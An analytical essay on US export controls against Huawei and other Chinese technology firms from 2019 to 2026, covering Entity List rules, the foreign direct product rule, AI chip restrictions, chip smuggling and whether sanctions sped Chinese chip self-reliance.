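Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security supports this reading in its *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020), which states that items outside the EAR are also outside the Entity List's requirements. Companies still needed a licence to share unpublished technical information from the United States with Huawei, even if it concerned a foreign chip. An engineer in California who sent Huawei confidential design documents for a chip made in Asia could break the rules even though selling the chip did not.

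The facts in the June article hold up well, but its framing was less exact. The word "sidestep" suggests evasion, as does the article's explanation, relayed in Telecompaper's *US chipmakers sidestep ban to maintain sales to Huawei* (2019), that companies had found ways to avoid labelling goods as American-made. Whether the ban applied to a chip depended on where the company had made it, what it contained and, in some cases, which technology had gone into it, not on its label. Telecompaper also wrote that American companies could sell technology supporting current Huawei products until mid-August, which makes the temporary licence sound broader than it was. Akin Gump had complained in May that many press reports made the same mistake.

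The article was right on its larger point, that the ban was weaker than it sounded. The government could also change the rules at any time. A legal commentary on JD Supra pointed out that if Commerce began counting every American part that needed a licence for Huawei, not just those that needed one for China, it would cut Huawei off from an enormous number of foreign-made goods. Officials later considered lowering the threshold to 10 per cent for Huawei, but in 2020 they widened the foreign direct product rule instead.

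### Huawei in the trade talks

Four days after the article, at the G20 summit in Japan, Trump announced that American companies could go on selling to Huawei. He said the companies "were not exactly happy" about losing the business. The regulations did not change. On 1 July John Sonderman, a senior enforcement official at the bureau, told staff in an email seen by Reuters to keep treating Huawei as a blacklisted company, with the presumption of denial. On 9 July Ross said that Commerce would grant licences where there was no threat to national security. By mid-August it had granted none, and it issued the first in November.

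Epstein and colleagues thought Trump's offer undermined the claim that Huawei was listed for national security reasons, and that the listing was more simply explained as a political move in the trade war. That is a fair reading of the president's remarks, but not necessarily of the whole government's motives. Triolo saw no consensus in the administration, where some officials wanted Huawei out of American and allied networks altogether and others wanted something to bargain with. In August, a day after Trump said the United States should not be doing business with Huawei, the Commerce Department extended the temporary licence and added 46 more of the company's affiliates to the Entity List.

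Trump treated Huawei as a bargaining chip, as Mozur and Zhong had expected in 2018. But he never completed the exchange, and Huawei stayed on the Entity List.

### Beijing's response

On 31 May China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it would create a list of "unreliable entities", meaning foreign companies, organisations and individuals that cut off supplies to Chinese companies for non-commercial reasons. It did not name any, but the description fitted almost every company that had stopped selling to Huawei. The ministry did not publish rules for the list until September 2020.

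In early June, Chinese officials also summoned large technology companies and warned them that they could face serious consequences if they cooperated with the American ban. Kate Conger reported the meetings in the *Times* on 8 June, according to UNAM's Spanish-language summary, *China summons tech giants to warn against cooperating with Trump ban* (2019). Dell, Microsoft and the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix attended.

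These companies could be punished under American law for supplying Huawei, and Beijing was threatening to punish them if they refused. One way to avoid both penalties was to sell foreign-made chips, which was legal in the United States and kept Huawei supplied. Sales resumed at about the time of the meetings, which suggests a connection, but nothing in the published accounts shows that the warnings caused the sales to resume.

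Beijing could also wait for Huawei to find other suppliers. In July, Fortune (2019) quoted the venture capitalist Ben Harburg, who argued that Washington had created a "moment of complete desperation" that frightened China into building up its own chip industry. Triolo thought more Chinese companies would now regard American suppliers as unreliable. Huawei was better placed than ZTE to replace them because it already designed its own phone processors. By December, the Wall Street Journal was reporting that Huawei had made smartphones without American chips.

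### Supercomputers and surveillance

Commerce used the Entity List against two more groups of Chinese technology organisations that year. On 21 June it announced that it was listing five that worked on supercomputers and their chips, including Sugon, one of China's main supercomputer makers. The department was concerned about military use, noting that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses of its machines and that another of the five, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, belonged to a research institute of the Chinese army. Unlike Huawei's listing, this one did not depend on any allegation that the companies had broken American sanctions.

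In October the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 more organisations over human rights in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the authorities had detained large numbers of Uighurs and other Muslims. Twenty were public bodies: the regional public security bureau, 18 local bureaus and a police college. The other eight were companies, including Hikvision and Dahua, global leaders in surveillance cameras with more than 50,000 employees between them. SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu were AI companies known for facial recognition, and iFlytek made voice recognition software. Xiamen Meiya Pico specialised in analysing forensic data, and Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* described Yixin as a nanotechnology company.

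The government accused the companies of taking part in a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time the bureau had listed companies for human rights violations that did not otherwise involve items covered by the EAR. The companies were listed for what they helped the police do, whether or not American parts were involved.

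Mozur had reported on some of these companies in April 2019, before the government acted. His *Times* article "One Month, 500,000 Face Scans" described how Chinese police were using facial recognition to pick out Uighurs in cities far from Xinjiang, and named the start-ups Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk as makers of the software. Commerce listed the first three in October 2019 and CloudWalk in 2020. The overlap shows that Mozur had identified companies that concerned officials, but not that his article prompted them to act. He probably wrote the *Times*'s news reports on the listings jointly, with the trade reporter Ana Swanson and Steve Lohr in June and with Swanson in October.

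Like Huawei's listing, the new ones covered only items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so SenseTime or Hikvision could still buy a foreign-made processor without a licence if it fell outside those rules.

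## From the Huawei sanctions to the contest over AI chips, 2020–2026

The legal route that let American chip makers keep supplying Huawei in 2019 lasted until August 2020. It existed because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) did not cover foreign-made chips with little controlled American content. The chips Huawei most needed had almost no American content. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed them in China, and TSMC, the world's largest contract chip maker, produced them in Taiwan. Lowering the content threshold would have left most of them uncovered. But TSMC used American machines, so the Commerce Department based its new rule on the use of those machines.

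### The foreign direct product rule

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2020) explained when the rules changed that the foreign direct product rule is separate from the test of American content and depends on how an item was made. An item with no American content can still need a licence if it was produced directly by American technology or software, or by a factory tool based on either.

On 15 May 2020 Commerce extended this rule to chips that Huawei or its listed affiliates had designed. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2020), a chip made abroad to a HiSilicon design now needed a licence if it was made with certain American-controlled chipmaking equipment and the seller knew it was going to Huawei. TSMC could not avoid the equipment condition because its factories relied on tools from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. It stopped taking new orders from Huawei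 and made its last shipments to the company in September, when a grace period ended. Although Huawei had been following the rules as written, Commerce said it had to amend rules "exploited by Huawei and HiSilicon", in a statement quoted by Alston & Bird (2020).

The May change barely affected the sales that the *Times* had reported in June 2019. Micron designs its own memory chips, so it could still sell Huawei the ones it made in Asia. Huawei could also have replaced HiSilicon's processors with standard processors from another company.

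Commerce closed both routes on 17 August by dropping the condition about who had designed the chip. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule* says the new version covers a wide range of off-the-shelf products. In 2019, the imaginary $20 chip from Malaysia could hold $4 of controlled American content without a licence. Now it needed a licence even if it held none, provided the factory used the specified American tools or software and the company knew the chip was for Huawei. Commerce also added 38 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, which already included 115.

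Officials still granted some licences, which let Qualcomm sell Huawei processors for 4G phones and Intel sell it laptop chips, until Commerce revoked several of them in 2024. Without a source of 5G processors, Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, and its revenue fell by almost 29 per cent in 2021.

### The October 2022 controls

The Huawei rule depended on knowing who the buyer was, but the controls Commerce adopted on 7 October 2022 applied to all of China, whether or not a buyer had done anything wrong. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the purpose of the controls since then as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed for frontier AI models, military and civilian.

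For AI chips, the 2022 rule set two thresholds. The first applied to a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was processing. Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The second applied to the speed at which the chip exchanged data with others, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. A chip needed a licence only if it met both thresholds, so Nvidia sold China the A800, an A100 with a slower connection. Commerce abolished the connection test a year later, and the A800 was restricted too.

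The other half of the policy restricted chipmaking. American toolmakers needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that made advanced processors or memory, and American citizens needed one to help those factories. In 2018 Commerce had cut off one company, Fujian Jinhua, from American tools after it was accused of theft. Now any Chinese company trying to make advanced chips faced much the same restriction.

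Commerce also extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced computing chips bound for China and, separately, to 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. Those two companies could no longer rely on foreign-made processors that their 2019 listing had not covered.

### Huawei's recovery

In late August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G speeds. The research firm TechInsights took one apart and found that SMIC had made its 7-nanometre processor. Huawei had therefore replaced TSMC, which it had lost as a supplier three years earlier, with a Chinese company.

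The phone was weaker evidence that China was catching up. TSMC had started mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018 and was making 3-nanometre chips by 2023, so SMIC was about five years behind, at the low end of Caixin's 2018 estimate.

Huawei's network business had always depended less on such advanced chips. In *House of Huawei*, the *Washington Post* reporter Eva Dou found that the company still led the world in 5G equipment sales in 2024. In a review of the book, *Want to Understand the New Cold War?*, Christophers (2025) concludes that Huawei "prevailed" over American opposition, but accepts that the opposition limited what it achieved. That seems right for equipment sales, but the contest had moved on to AI chips, where Huawei was further behind.

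Huawei's AI processors are called Ascend. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, estimates that the Ascend 910C achieves 60 to 70 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, when running language models. The 910C has only about a seventh of the throughput of the B300, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, on the low-precision arithmetic that newer chips use to run models quickly. These are rough figures from a small trade site, and the second comparison favours Nvidia because the B300 is built for that kind of arithmetic.

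Estimates of output vary as widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. In September 2026, Huawei brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960, with the version for training models due three quarters earlier than planned. But it admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

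Some of the Ascend chips were made outside China. In 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor in an Ascend 910B. TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the Huawei part, though Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million such processors through front companies. TSMC needed a licence only if it knew the chips were for Huawei, so a buyer could get around the rule by hiding their destination. Some of the apparent recovery in 2024 and 2025 therefore came from evading export controls.

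### Mozur's reporting on chips and computing power

Mozur continued to report on chips from Taiwan, often with John Liu. In August 2023, weeks before the Mate 60 Pro went on sale, they profiled Morris Chang, the founder of TSMC and one of the industry's best-informed figures. Chang told them that the United States and its allies held all the industry's choke points and could easily hold Chinese factories back. In March 2018, by contrast, Mozur and Raymond Zhong had written that most observers thought it was only a matter of time before those factories caught up.

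In June 2025 Mozur and Adam Satariano, a technology correspondent in Europe, widened the subject from chips to the data centres that house them. Their article, "A.I. Computing Power Is Splitting the World Into Haves and Have-Nots", drew on Oxford University research and reported that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work. Researchers in the more than 150 countries without AI data centres had to rent computing power from far away, which was often slow and expensive.

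The count shows where the machines are, but companies can use machines in other countries. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia, for example, and until November 2026 American rules did little to stop this. The article's map therefore probably understates the computing power available to China, though it shows fairly accurately who owns the equipment.

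The United Arab Emirates was trying to become one of the countries with the most computing power. In September 2025 the *Times* published "In Giant Deals, U.A.E. Got Chips, and the Trump Team Got Crypto Riches", probably by Eric Lipton, David Yaffe-Bellany, Bradley Hope, Tripp Mickle and Mozur. The article described two agreements reached within weeks of each other in May 2025. A firm backed by the Emirati state used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for a $2 billion investment. The White House then agreed to let the Emirates buy hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips, many of them for G42, an Emirati company whose ties to China had worried American officials.

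The reporters wrote that they had no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other, and the White House denied any conflict of interest. The remaining evidence, the deals' timing and overlapping personnel, justifies an inquiry but doesn't prove an exchange. The article still adds to a question Mozur and Zhong raised over ZTE in 2018, about what happens to export controls when a president can trade them for something else.

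### Nvidia and China in December 2026

President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a more powerful version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers after meeting Xi Jinping in 2025. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications individually in January 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, explains that the chips had to travel from TSMC's factories in Taiwan through the United States, where the government charged a 25 per cent tariff, on their way to China. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

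Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was Beijing. When ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, each was thought to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

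Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Other buyers may have paid for many of the chips, or the stockpile estimate may be too high.

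Chinese companies were also getting Nvidia chips without permission. In October 2025, the *Times* reported on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American officials suspected of helping Chinese firms evade the controls. Roush (2026), in *How the NY Times broke its NVIDIA story*, quotes two of the reporters, Tripp Mickle and Ana Swanson, and does not mention Mozur. Swanson thought the decisive find was trade records showing huge shipments of Blackwell equipment from California to Malaysia.

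Megaspeed's early history was odd for a company that bought billions of dollars of chips. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, summarizes the *Times*'s findings. In October 2023, Commerce barred sales of AI chips to companies with Chinese headquarters anywhere in the world. Three weeks later, Megaspeed's owner transferred it to a new Singapore company, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

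Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as his first acknowledgement that the chips had been smuggled to China. Jensen Huang had a personal relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence.

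In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it "believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". He said he did not think Alice Huang was a spy and denied giving her confidential information. His claim about customers covers only what Nvidia believed. Under the EAR, a company can have "knowledge" of a violation if it knew one was highly probable and consciously disregarded the facts, so an honest belief reached by ignoring warnings may not be a defence. McGuire, who favours tighter controls, saw a "massive compliance failure" but left it to investigators to decide what Nvidia knew. Huang could not or would not tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, so the scale of the smuggling cannot be judged from the testimony.

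Commerce had already changed the rules so that, from 19 November, companies needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned users there. They also needed one to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they knew it would provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million on the scale that multiplies speed by bit length. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre could provide the power of roughly 760 H200s before the rule applies. The rule has no de minimis exemption, so a supplier cannot avoid it by putting American chips in a foreign-made server.

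The rule could close the gap in Mozur and Satariano's map between where computers are and who uses them. It will be hard to enforce, since a Chinese customer can rent through a subsidiary or middleman as easily as it can buy through one. McGuire also noted that companies could still sell chips without a licence to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States. He expected Congress to pass further measures by the end of the year, including bans on selling Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and on exporting the most advanced chipmaking machines that Chinese factories could still buy.

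On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed its own controls, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some connected with models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covered installing restricted models overseas but exempted foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It also exempted technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Washington, by contrast, had just begun to restrict remote use of its chips.

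### Whether the sanctions hastened self-reliance

Scott Kennedy and Paul Triolo had argued in 2018 and 2019 that American pressure would push China towards making its own chips. Others thought China was already doing so as fast as it could. Adam Segal's 2019 essay, republished by WITA, supports the second view on spending, which was under way before the Huawei listing. Over the previous several years Beijing had mobilised $100 billion to $150 billion in public and private funds for the chip industry, and China had 30 new factories or production lines under construction or planned.

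But subsidies alone had not given Chinese chip makers demanding customers. Before 2020, Huawei had TSMC make its best processors, and Chinese internet companies bought Nvidia's chips. Neither had much reason to accept worse domestic alternatives. The controls gave Huawei a reason to work with SMIC, and companies such as Alibaba a reason to try Ascend chips and adapt their software to them. The sanctions probably did most to speed up self-reliance by creating this demand.

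Sales in 2026 fit that explanation. Huawei's Eric Xu claimed that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' Russian report *Глава Huawei* (2026), although Huawei conceded that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect. Hart cites a projection that Ascend will have about 60 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market by the end of the year. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips as a whole to take 90 per cent of the market.

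Market share is a poor measure of progress, though. Suppose Chinese companies want a million AI chips and domestic factories can make 600,000. If nobody can import any, Chinese chips have the whole market and buyers are still 400,000 short. China's position in 2026 was similar, with Huawei unable to meet demand while H200s sat in Hong Kong. Beijing's own import limits had also raised the domestic share, so American policy was not the only cause of the increase.

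There is good evidence that the controls slowed production. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its finest chips, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let their only maker, ASML, export them to China. SMIC has to expose each layer several times with older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Both arguments can be right, because the controls seem to have made Chinese companies switch to domestic chips sooner while making those chips scarcer and worse than they would otherwise have been.

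In *Chinese Sputnik Moments?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper published in August 2026, Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2026) collected almost 14 million Chinese patent publications and concentrated on technologies that the US Defense Department considers critical. They found that patents increased alongside other signs of innovation and that, on four measures based on the patents' text, quality had not declined relative to American patents. Giants such as Huawei did not dominate patenting, and universities contributed far more than state-owned enterprises. Fewer than one in ten of the critical-technology patents involved an inventor with American experience or training.

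These results count against the idea that Chinese innovation is mostly imitation or depends on a few companies that Washington can blacklist. They also suggest that China had many researchers to draw on when the supply of American technology became uncertain. They cannot show whether the sanctions sped up or slowed the research, because a rise in patents after 2018 could be the continuation of an older trend. Patents are also an imperfect measure of chipmaking ability, since a chipmaker may hold many patents and still produce a large share of defective chips. A better test would compare technologies covered by the controls with similar ones that were not, before and after each rule took effect, and would measure the output of working chips as well as patents.
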